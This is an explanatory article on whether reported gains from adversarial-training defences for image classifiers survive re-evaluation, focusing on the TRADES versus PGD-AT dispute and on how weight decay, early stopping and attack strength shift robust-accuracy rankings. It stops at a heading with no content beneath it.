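# Do reported gains in adversarial training defences hold up when they are tested again?

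## What is being compared when one defence is said to beat another?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image, stored as a list of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed set. Someone who knows the network can usually change its answer by shifting the pixel values so slightly that a person sees no difference. Adversarial training defends against this by feeding the network altered images during training and teaching it to label them correctly. It is among the few defences that have held up, out of many proposed, and much of the later work consists of variants of it. A typical paper changes the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) and reports that the network labels a few per cent more images correctly under attack than one trained with plain adversarial training. Whether such a gain is real depends on what the two accuracy figures measure.

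### Adversarial examples and two kinds of accuracy

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term adversarial example for an image altered in this way. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise does far less harm. When noise made handwritten digits almost unreadable to a person, the network still classified about half of them correctly. With adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong, it classified none correctly. An adversarial example is therefore a worst case that somebody has to search for, and most of the difficulty in measuring defences comes from that search.

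With enough changes, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so the changes must be limited. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) counts an altered image as a valid adversarial example if the network gets it wrong and its distance from the original is at most ε, the perturbation limit. For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. At ε = 0.5, defence becomes impossible because the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey.

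*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses the now-common definitions of clean and robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly both unchanged and under every possible change within ε, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without its ε. Some papers report robust error instead, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

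### FGSM, PGD and the training objective

An attacker needs to know which way to push each pixel value. The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a network with weights θ gives image x a low probability of having its true label y. Its gradient with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, keeps only the signs:

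$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full ε, up or down, in a single step.

An invented classifier takes three pixel values, computes the score 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.5, and answers "cat" when the score is positive. For the image x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), the score is 0.30, and "cat" is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers the first value, raises the second and lowers the third. With ε = 0.03, a little under 8/255, the image becomes (0.47, 0.43, 0.57), the score drops to −0.06 and the answer changes. The score moves by 0.36, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so even with weights averaging 0.01 in size, the same ε would move the score by 0.92. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained adversarial examples as the accumulated effect of many tiny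 changes that all move the score in the same direction.

For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the most damaging change that exists. Deep networks bend, and the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way by the time the image has moved by ε. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore measures the gradient again after each of several smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

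The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within ε of it. It moves every pixel value by the step size α, returns any value more than ε from the original to that limit (the projection Π), then recomputes the gradient and repeats. PGD-k does this k times. In the three-value example, with α = 0.01 and a start at the original image, three steps reach the same point as FGSM, and the projection cancels a fourth. In a deep network, the gradient's sign for some pixel value may flip after the second step, and PGD can then reverse the change to that value where FGSM would have overshot.

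Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built a training method on this attack. It is the plain adversarial training, PGD-AT for short, that later papers set out to beat. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is an attack that searches, with the weights fixed, for the change δ within ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation searches for weights that keep this worst loss low on average. In practice the two alternate. PGD alters a batch of training images using the current weights, a training step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and PGD attacks the next batch using the new weights. For CIFAR-10, Mądry's team used seven PGD steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255.

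If training solved this problem exactly and reached a low enough loss, the network would come with a guarantee, because the loss at any other change can't be higher than the loss at the worst one. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so it provides no such guarantee, and a poor approximation can make the method fail. When ε was large, networks the team trained on FGSM images showed no resistance to PGD.

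### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.3%. It scores 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Each of the last three figures is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy in the strict sense, so the lowest is the closest to it. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but a failed attack may have missed a change that would fool the network. Evaluations count every failed attack as a robust image, so any error from missed changes makes the figure too high.

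Computing the true value is impractical for networks of this size. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer (in the worst case, the work required by every known method grows explosively). Running PGD for more steps helps, up to a point. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD breaks most of the images it can break within relatively few steps, but that some take thousands, and there is no way of knowing beforehand which ones.

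Now take two defences, A and B. Write R for true robust accuracy, M for the measured figure and g = M − R for the gap between them, which is never negative. Then

$$M_A - M_B = (R_A - R_B) + (g_A - g_B)$$

The first bracket is the difference a reader wants to know. The second can be positive or negative, since the two gaps need not be equal. Going by the upper bounds alone, R_A could be anywhere from 0 to M_A and R_B anywhere from 0 to M_B, so the true difference could be anywhere from −M_B to +M_A, which is almost no information. Showing that A is ahead requires a lower bound for A that exceeds the upper bound for B, and that means proving, for enough images, that no change within ε fools network A. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that the networks with the best measured robustness were mostly not the ones for which anyone could prove much.

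Suppose a test set has 1,000 images. Under a weak attack, network A still labels 560 correctly and network B 530, so a paper reports that A leads by three points, 56% to 53%. A stronger attack then breaks 90 more images on A and 30 more on B. A falls to 47% and B to 50%, which reverses the order although neither network has changed. The weak attack had missed at least 90 breakable images on A and at least 30 on B, and A's lead came entirely from that difference. The order could change again under a still stronger attack, because 47% and 50% are also only upper bounds on the networks' robust accuracy.

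A weak attack can rank defences wrongly if the gap between measured and true robustness varies from one defence to another. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) found that it varies widely. (They call the gap "obscurity" and define it using loss instead of accuracy.) PixelDefend, which cleans up each image before classifying it, scored 75% on CIFAR-10 under the original style of test, against 47% for PGD-AT. Stronger attacks brought PixelDefend below 10% and left PGD-AT's score about the same.

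Variants of adversarial training seldom collapse like that, but their claimed gains are also much smaller. A gain can disappear if stronger attacks lower the new variant's accuracy by a few points more than that of the defence it is compared with. The drop is sometimes larger than a few points. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) reports, as an extreme case, a network that scored 71.08% under PGD-20 and 60.63% under a stronger set of attacks. It was trained with MART, a variant that treats misclassified training images differently from the rest.

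Several attacks together give a tighter bound on robust accuracy than any of them alone, provided their results are combined image by image. If two attacks each break 500 of 1,000 images, and 400 of those images are the same, robust accuracy is at most 40%, though either attack alone would put it at 50%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting partly because it avoids a common confusion, where defence A wins under attack X and defence B wins under attack Y, leaving it unclear which is stronger. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) applied it to 660 altered versions of each image, requiring a correct answer on all of them. The defence that had looked the most robust came last, at 0.3%, but every other defence had also dropped to nearly zero, so the order hardly matters.

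### Where a reported difference can come from

Even a perfect attack would leave open why A scores higher than B. A difference between two reported figures can come from any of these:

- the defence's own loss, which is what the paper usually claims credit for
- the training recipe, meaning everything else in training, such as the network, the data, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights)
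- the checkpoint, meaning which saved state of the network the researchers chose to test
- the attack and its settings
- chance

Several groups, including Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, have measured how much each of these changes robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The table's example of a changed loss is TRADES, a variant that penalises the difference between a network's predictions for clean and altered images.

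| What changes | Comparison | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | PGD-AT, then TRADES, in one pipeline (Gowal and colleagues) | 50.8%, 51.9% |
| Recipe: network | PGD-AT with 36 million weights, then 186 million (Gowal and colleagues) | 50.8%, 52.9% |
| Recipe: data | PGD-AT without, then with, 500,000 extra images (Gowal and colleagues) | 50.8%, 58.4% |
| Checkpoint | PGD-AT at the end of training, then at its best (Rice and colleagues) | 48.6%, 56.8% |
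| Attack | One PGD-AT network under PGD-20, then PGD-7 (Mądry and colleagues) | 45.8%, 50.0% |
| Chance | Ten training runs of PGD-AT (Gowal and colleagues) | 50.8% ± 0.2 |

The rows use different attacks, so results are comparable only within a row. The row with extra data also involves a larger batch and fewer training steps. Still, changing the loss produces one of the smallest differences in the table.

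The checkpoint row is the most likely to mislead, because a paper may not report which checkpoint was used. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, which Rice and her co-authors named robust overfitting. Testing a new method at its peak and the baseline at the end of training gives the new method an advantage of about eight points. Using the test images to choose the peak is also a fault, though it made little difference in their data. On a smaller network, robust accuracy was 53.3% when the checkpoint was chosen using the test images and 53.1% when it was chosen using 1,000 held-out training images.

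Small changes to the training procedure can also help as much as a new loss. When Gowal and colleagues trained without extra data, weight averaging (testing a running average of the network's weights instead of the final weights) improved on PGD-AT by as much as the TRADES loss did.

Attacks with the same name can also give different results. Rice and colleagues tested a TRADES network and a PGD-AT network with the kind of 20-step PGD attack used in the TRADES paper, then with their own implementation of PGD. Their implementation lowered both scores by 0.9 points, so the ranking didn't change. If they had copied one score from an earlier paper and measured only the other, the comparison could have been off by 0.9 points. Carlini's group says that if later work has cut a defence's score from 99% to 80%, the figure to compare against is 80%, and the original is wrong.

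Results vary between training runs because the initial weights and the order of the training images are random, and the limited number of test images adds sampling error. The variation between runs is small compared with the other factors, but a gain of two or three tenths of a point from a single run cannot be reliably distinguished from it.

### Three ways of testing a published defence again

The easiest way to re-evaluate a defence is to attack the released network again. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, did this on a large scale with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Of more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, all but two scored below their published figures, 13 of them by over ten points. Anyone can check that the network misclassifies the altered images, so a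 lower score proves that the published figure was too high, provided the new attack keeps to the ε of the original claim. Failure at a larger ε may show that a defence is of little practical use, but it does not refute the original claim.

Retesting a network with a new attack cannot show why it scores as it does. A network that owes its lead to a bigger architecture or a lucky checkpoint will keep that lead under even the strongest attack. Retesting also requires the exact network that the paper tested, which is why Carlini and colleagues ask authors to publish it along with their code.

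Rerunning the original code tests whether the procedure yields the published figure and how much that figure depends on choices the paper does not discuss. Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to the end of training. The best checkpoint reached 55.9%, close to the published 56.6%, but the final one reached only 49.4%, so reproducing the figure depended on stopping at the right point. A rerun repeats any mistakes in the code. It also does not separate the loss from the recipe, so it cannot show which of them produced an advantage over PGD-AT.

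Separating the effect of the loss from that of the training recipe requires the third and most laborious kind of re-evaluation, which retrains every method under one recipe and attacks all the resulting networks in the same way. Any remaining differences larger than the spread between runs are due to the losses. Carlini's group mentions an earlier project whose members spent five times as long re-implementing defences as attacking them. A re-implementation may also be faulty, so a careful team first checks that it can reproduce a known result. The pipeline of Gowal and colleagues gave 52.9% robust accuracy for PGD-AT in a setting where the network of Rice and her co-authors scores 53.4%, which is close enough to trust the pipeline.

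Retraining does not show whether the original figure was right for the original network. A shared recipe can also be unfair, because a learning-rate schedule and weight decay that suit PGD-AT may not suit a variant, so a tie under one recipe does not rule out a real advantage under another. Tuning the recipe separately for each method addresses this problem, but it requires many more training runs and makes it debatable whether every method got the same amount of tuning.

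## Is TRADES better than plain adversarial training?

Researchers disagreed for two years about whether TRADES, one of the most successful variants of adversarial training, beats PGD-AT. Its inventors reported in 2019 that it led by more than nine points. In 2020 a second group found PGD-AT slightly ahead, and later that year a third found TRADES ahead by about one point. A fourth group then traced the reversals to weight decay, a setting that few readers would think to check. Later networks score higher, but the dispute is still instructive because the groups published enough detail to show what changed the ranking each time.

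### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived TRADES from a theory of two-class classifiers. The label y is +1 or −1, and the network's answer is the sign of its score f(x), so f(x)y is positive when the answer is correct. Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

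An image adds to robust error either because the network already mislabels it, or because the network labels it correctly and some change within ε flips the answer. Zhang and colleagues call the share of correctly labelled images that an attacker can flip the boundary error, since these images lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the score crosses zero. No image can be in both groups, so

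$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under the PGD-20 attack. Its natural error is therefore 12.7%. Its measured boundary error, the share of images it classifies correctly until they are attacked, is 41.5%, which is most of its robust error.

Lowering natural error can raise robust error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give an example with points spread evenly along a line divided into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because each point lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always predicts +1 gets half the points wrong, but no perturbation can change its prediction, so its robust error is 50%. The example proves that accuracy and robustness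 can conflict, but it doesn't show how much they conflict for photographs, where inputs with different labels needn't be so close together.

### How the split becomes a loss

A network cannot learn by directly minimising the number of errors, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Training usually minimises a surrogate instead, a smoother loss φ that is large when f(x)y is negative and small when f(x)y is well above zero. The theory requires φ to be classification-calibrated, which roughly means that minimising it leads to the more probable label for every input.

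For such a loss there is a known function ψ that converts excess loss into a limit on excess error. With R\* for the lowest value that any classifier could reach,

$$R_{\text{nat}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big)$$

where R_φ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs. For the hinge loss, max(1 − f(x)y, 0), ψ leaves its argument unchanged, so the excess error is at most the excess loss.

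The boundary error needs two steps. Zhang and colleagues first count every input whose answer an attacker can change, including inputs that the network had wrong to begin with, which can only make the number larger. An answer changes when f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, that is, when their product is negative. They then replace this yes-or-no count with φ:

$$R_{\text{bdy}}(f) \le \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')f(x) < 0\} \le \mathbb{E}\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

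Here x′ ranges over all altered versions of x within ε, and λ is a positive number that the user chooses. The true label y no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the term measures whether the network gives the same answer before and after the change, even if that answer is wrong.

Adding the two bounds gives an upper limit on robust error, and TRADES trains a network to make a practical version of that limit small. The practical version omits ψ⁻¹, handles more than two classes, and turns 1/λ into a multiplier on the second term, usually written β. In the form that Gowal and colleagues use, the loss for one image is

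$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)$$

where p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ(x) ln(pᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x′)), which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they separate.

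The theory does not settle whether this loss is better than the PGD-AT loss, which is also an upper bound on robust error. Zhang and colleagues argue that the PGD-AT bound may be loose on complex data, and they prove that no bound of their own kind could be tighter for every data distribution. Their proof constructs a case in which the bound is almost exact, using two data points and a classifier that always outputs −1. No attack can change that output, so the boundary term nearly vanishes, whereas in the Mądry network it makes up most of the error. They also compared the two sides of the bound on the real task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s at ε = 0.1, and found them less than 0.7 percentage points apart. But this task was easy enough for robust accuracy to exceed 99%, so experiments are needed to show whether TRADES helps on photographs.

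### What the penalty does to a single prediction

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", and the altered version 0.5 for each. The cross-entropy on the clean image is −ln 0.7 = 0.357. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082. With β = 6, the value Zhang and colleagues used for their best result, the TRADES loss is 0.357 + 6 × 0.082 = 0.85. PGD-AT uses only the altered image, so its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69.

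The sizes of the losses matter less than what would reduce them. If the network also gave the clean image 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence would fall to zero and the TRADES loss to 0.69, while the PGD-AT loss would not change. So with β = 6, the TRADES loss is lower for a network that is equally unsure about both images than for one that recognises the clean cat but is unsure about the altered one. With β = 1 the order reverses, because the confident prediction then gives a loss of 0.44. For these numbers, the switch comes at β ≈ 4.1.

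The same trade-off appears in trained networks. On ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer network, increasing β from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same increase raised robust accuracy by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

TRADES also builds its altered training images differently. It searches for the change that moves the prediction furthest from the prediction on the clean image, rather than the change that most raises the loss on the true label. That distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so an attack starting there would have no direction to follow. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise first. It then takes ten PGD steps of 0.007 with ε = 0.031, slightly below 8/255, and adjusts the weights to lower both terms of the loss.

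### The lead that Zhang and colleagues reported

For their main experiment Zhang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers and ten times the standard width, and attacked it with PGD-20. TRADES scored 56.6% and PGD-AT 47.0%. The rows in their comparison have several origins:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Origin of the row | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
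| TRADES, β = 6 | their own training run | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | their own training run | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| PGD-AT | an earlier paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Loss on altered images added as a penalty | their own training run | 85.3% | 45.9% |
| A defence with provable guarantees | a checkpoint released by its inventors | 27.1% | 23.5% |
| Five defences that rely on gradient masking | the same earlier paper | not given | 0% to 15% |

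The gradient-masking defences only make an attacker's gradients misleading and had already failed under better attacks, so the important comparison is with PGD-AT. The PGD-AT network in the table came from elsewhere, but Zhang and colleagues also trained their own for another experiment. It reached 47.7% accuracy under the same attack. Using that result would cut TRADES's lead from 9.6 points to 8.9, so the borrowed network explains little of the gap.

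A weak PGD attack doesn't explain TRADES's lead either. Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the TRADES score by only 0.2 points. With β = 1, TRADES beat PGD-AT on both clean and robust accuracy, which made it hard to dismiss the method as trading clean accuracy for robustness. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with a loss that adds the error on altered images to the error on clean ones, using the same batch size and learning rate as for TRADES. It trailed TRADES by almost 11 points, but this comparison doesn't test TRADES against PGD-AT, which trains on altered images alone.

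Other results from the same work are mixed. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, TRADES scored 96.1% and PGD-AT scored 96.0%. In a public contest at NeurIPS 2018, an entry built on TRADES came first among roughly 2,000 submissions, and attackers needed changes 11% larger on average to fool it than to fool the runner-up. The win is good evidence for the whole system, but contest entries differ in much more than their loss, so it is weak evidence that the TRADES penalty itself helped.

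The training schedule turned out to matter more than any of these. The TRADES paper describes training on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, but the released code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and stops at epoch 76.

### Stopping PGD-AT early removes the lead

One epoch after the learning rate cut is a good time to stop because of robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained to the end, PGD-AT's robust accuracy fell from a peak of 56.8% to 48.6%, and that of TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4%, even as the training loss kept falling.

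Robust accuracy also fell from its peak on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, it fell from 28.1% to 21.4%. On ImageNet, which has far larger images, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% at ε = 4/255. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but lowered the peak. Larger networks reached higher peaks, but their robust accuracy still fell afterwards.

Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on an 18-layer network. Training to the end with cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, gave 51.2%. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Stopping early gave 53.1% without any added technique. Only early stopping combined with extra images clearly beat early stopping alone, at 59.8%.

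When training was stopped at its best point, PGD-AT had 56.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had published for TRADES. Under the PGD-20 attack used in the TRADES work, PGD-AT scored 57.7%, against 55.9% for the TRADES rerun. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains reported for newer algorithms over PGD-AT. At the end of training, by contrast, the two methods were only 0.8 points apart, and using a different version of PGD can change a score by more than that.

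Rice and colleagues picked these best checkpoints using the test images, but their check with held-out images suggests that this adds only about 0.2 points, and it helped both methods. It is less clear whether the two methods used the same architecture. Rice and colleagues say their PGD-AT network has 28 layers and is the same as the one in the TRADES work, but Zhang and colleagues say that one has 34. If the PGD-AT network was smaller, PGD-AT was at a disadvantage, which makes its result more impressive.

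Early stopping explains much of TRADES's large original lead, because Zhang's group tested TRADES close to its peak and compared it with PGD-AT trained without early stopping. But early stopping cannot explain why PGD-AT did better when Rice and colleagues tested both methods at their best, so something else in the two recipes must have differed.

### TRADES ahead again

Gowal and colleagues trained a 28-layer network with each loss in the same pipeline. They chose each checkpoint by its accuracy under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images, separate from the test set, and tested the final networks with a much stronger combination of attacks. TRADES led by 1.1 points, 51.9% to 50.8%. With 500,000 extra training images, the lead was about the same, 59.5% to 58.4%. They pointed out that the lead contradicted the conclusion of Rice and colleagues.

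A lead of that size is small but hard to attribute to chance, since it is several times the spread between PGD-AT runs. The TRADES result comes from the better of two trained networks, chosen by their performance on the validation images. If TRADES runs vary about as much as PGD-AT runs, this selection adds at most 0.13 points on average, so most of the lead remains.

The same experiments also separate the two ways in which TRADES departs from PGD-AT, namely the attack that it uses to alter training images and the loss that it then applies to the weights. Gowal and colleagues trained all four combinations without extra data:

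| What the training attack tries to raise | PGD-AT loss on the weights | TRADES loss on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the true label (as in PGD-AT) | 50.8% robust, 84.9% clean | 52.8% robust, 83.0% clean |
| Distance from the clean prediction (as in TRADES) | 48.5% robust, 88.2% clean | 51.9% robust, 82.7% clean |

The TRADES loss gave higher robust accuracy with either attack used to alter the images. The TRADES attack, which the derivation calls for, gave slightly lower robust accuracy than the ordinary attack under either loss, so the benefit in this setting came entirely from the TRADES loss. With extra data, however, robust accuracy under the TRADES loss was 59.5% with the TRADES attack and 59.0% with the ordinary one.

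Without extra data, weight averaging improved PGD-AT by 1.4 points, while switching to the TRADES loss improved it by 1.1. With extra data, the gains were 0.7 and 1.0 points respectively. Averaging also kept robust accuracy near its peak for about 25 epochs, so the choice of checkpoint mattered less. A paper that introduced a new loss and also added weight averaging could report more than double the gain from the loss alone.

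### One setting accounts for the reversals

By the end of 2020, three careful comparisons had produced contradictory results. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found two facts that early stopping did not explain: TRADES already stopped early in its own code, and the PGD-AT network of Rice and colleagues was more robust than Mądry's even when trained to the end without early stopping.

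A review of the code and papers for 21 adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 found little agreement on basic settings. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 images. Nine of the methods used a weight decay of 0.0002, a value that probably spread from Mądry's original code. Eight used 0.0005, which is common in ordinary deep learning, and the other four used 0.0001.

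In the slides for their conference talk, Pang and colleagues compared the weight decay used in three earlier tests of TRADES against PGD-AT. Zhang and colleagues had used 0.0002 for both methods, and Gowal and colleagues had used 0.0005 for both. Rice and colleagues had used 0.0005 for PGD-AT but ran the public TRADES code with its default of 0.0002. TRADES won when the two values were equal and lost when PGD-AT had the larger one. Pang and colleagues wrote that nobody had made a mistake in measurement.

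A coincidence across three papers would not prove much, since they also differed in networks, attacks and code. The stronger evidence is that Pang and colleagues trained both methods in one codebase, on the 34-layer network at ε = 8/255, with each of the two values. Pairing their AutoAttack results in the three ways reproduces the whole sequence:

| Weight decay | Pairing used by | PGD-AT | TRADES | Lead of TRADES |
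|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 for both | Zhang and colleagues | 48.7% | 50.9% | +2.2 |
| 0.0005 for PGD-AT, 0.0002 for TRADES | Rice and colleagues | 52.2% | 50.9% | −1.3 |
| 0.0005 for both | Gowal and colleagues | 52.2% | 53.8% | +1.6 |

Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 was worth 3.5 points to PGD-AT and 2.9 points to TRADES. Both figures exceed the benefit of choosing TRADES over PGD-AT in either matched pair. The stronger attack did not hurt TRADES in the comparison. At the higher weight decay its lead was 0.8 points under PGD-10 and 1.6 points under AutoAttack, the opposite of what one would expect if its advantage came from fooling a weak attack. (Some TRADES training runs are unstable, which is a separate problem.)

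Weight decay does not explain the size of TRADES's original lead. Zhang and colleagues used the same weight decay for both methods and found a gap of more than nine points. In the later experiments, the two methods differed by 2.5 points under PGD-10 when both used a weight decay of 0.0002. Much of the change comes from PGD-AT's higher score, which rose from about 47% in the original comparison to 52.1% at its best checkpoint in the later experiments. Most likely, early stopping closed most of the gap, and unequal weight decay then put PGD-AT ahead of TRADES in the comparison by Rice and colleagues.

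It is only partly clear why such a small change has such an effect. With less weight decay, the network learns faster at first and starts to overfit sooner. This does not fully explain the effect, because a weight decay of 0.0005 still gave better robustness when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate much earlier for the smaller values, before overfitting began. Pictures of the decision boundary suggest that stronger weight decay keeps the boundary farther from the images.

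Changing the weight decay affected PGD-AT's robustness much more than its clean accuracy. At weight decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005, its clean accuracy was 85.9%, 86.1% and 86.1%, while its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.4%, 48.7% and 52.2%. Someone who tuned weight decay on unaltered images would therefore have had no reason to prefer any of the three settings. Rice and colleagues had varied weight decay as a remedy for overfitting, but in steps of a factor of ten, which were too coarse to compare 0.0002 with 0.0005.

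### How much the other settings matter

Pang and colleagues varied a range of other settings around a PGD-AT baseline. Most of these tests used ResNet-18, and some used the wide 34-layer network. A selection:

| Change to the PGD-AT recipe | Network | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0001 | wide | AutoAttack | 52.2% to 46.4% |
| Batch size from 128 to 512, learning rate unchanged | wide | PGD-10 | 56.6% to 50.2% |
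| Batch size from 128 to 512, learning rate raised to match | wide | PGD-10 | 56.6% to 55.5% |
| Optimiser from SGD with momentum to Adam | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.5% to 44.0% |
| Weaker training attacks in early epochs | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.5% to 46.0% |
| Label smoothing from 0 to 0.3 | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.5% to 49.2% |
| Activation function from ReLU to Softplus | ResNet-18 | PGD-10 | 53.6% to 54.3% |
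| Batch normalisation mode from training to evaluation | wide | AutoAttack | 52.2% to 51.9% |
| Learning rate warmed up over 10 epochs | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 48.5% to 48.3% |

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam may have done worse because it was tested with only one learning rate. Label smoothing trains the network to be less than fully certain of the true class. Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU activation. Batch normalisation rescales signals inside the network, using the current batch's statistics in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. Zhang and colleagues created altered images in evaluation mode and Rice and colleagues in training mode, which might also have explained why their results disagreed. Across six architectures, using evaluation mode changed accuracy under PGD-10 by less than 0.6 points, though it raised clean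 accuracy by one to two points.

Several of these effects are no larger than the spread between training runs, but others are larger. Quadrupling the batch size without adjusting the learning rate lowers PGD-AT's score by 6.4 points, several times the gain from the TRADES loss. If a paper's baseline used mismatched settings, that whole difference could look like a gain from the new method.

Training with attacks that start weak and grow stronger raised clean accuracy by more than three points. It lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points under PGD-10 but by 2.5 points under AutoAttack, which shows that the choice of test attack can hide a loss of robustness.

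Raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also helped TRADES. On a wider 34-layer network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.6% to 54.4% and clean accuracy by one point. On the original network, in conditions close to those of the TRADES paper, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.9% to 54.6%. Both scores beat every published network trained without extra data on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time. The original settings had therefore understated TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack by about three points, while the untuned baseline had made its lead over plain adversarial training look too large. In work done at about the same time, Gowal and colleagues reached 57.2% using the TRADES loss with a larger network and weight averaging.

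### A lead in robustness at a cost in clean accuracy

When both methods used the same weight decay and early stopping, the two later groups found that TRADES was one to two points more robust than PGD-AT on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy was about two points lower, at 82.7% against 84.9% for Gowal and colleagues and 84.0% against 86.1% for Pang and colleagues. The result in which TRADES with β = 1 did better than PGD-AT on both measures came from the comparison with a PGD-AT network trained without early stopping.

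TRADES may therefore mostly give a different balance between accuracy and robustness, one that PGD-AT could reach by other means. Gowal and colleagues tried a very simple way, training PGD-AT with changes 20% larger than the test limit (ε = 9.6/255 instead of 8/255). Its robust accuracy rose from 50.8% to 51.8%, 0.1 points below TRADES, and its clean accuracy was 83.6%, nearly a point above TRADES. On this evidence, the TRADES loss has no clear advantage over PGD-AT trained with a larger ε.

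With the 500,000 extra images, the same change helped less. PGD-AT's robust accuracy rose only from 58.4% to 58.8%, and TRADES stayed ahead at 59.5%. PGD-AT had higher clean accuracy, 89.4% against 88.4%, so even here the choice depends on whether 0.7 points of robust accuracy are worth giving up one point of clean accuracy.

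## Does ATDA's advantage survive a larger perturbation and a different test?

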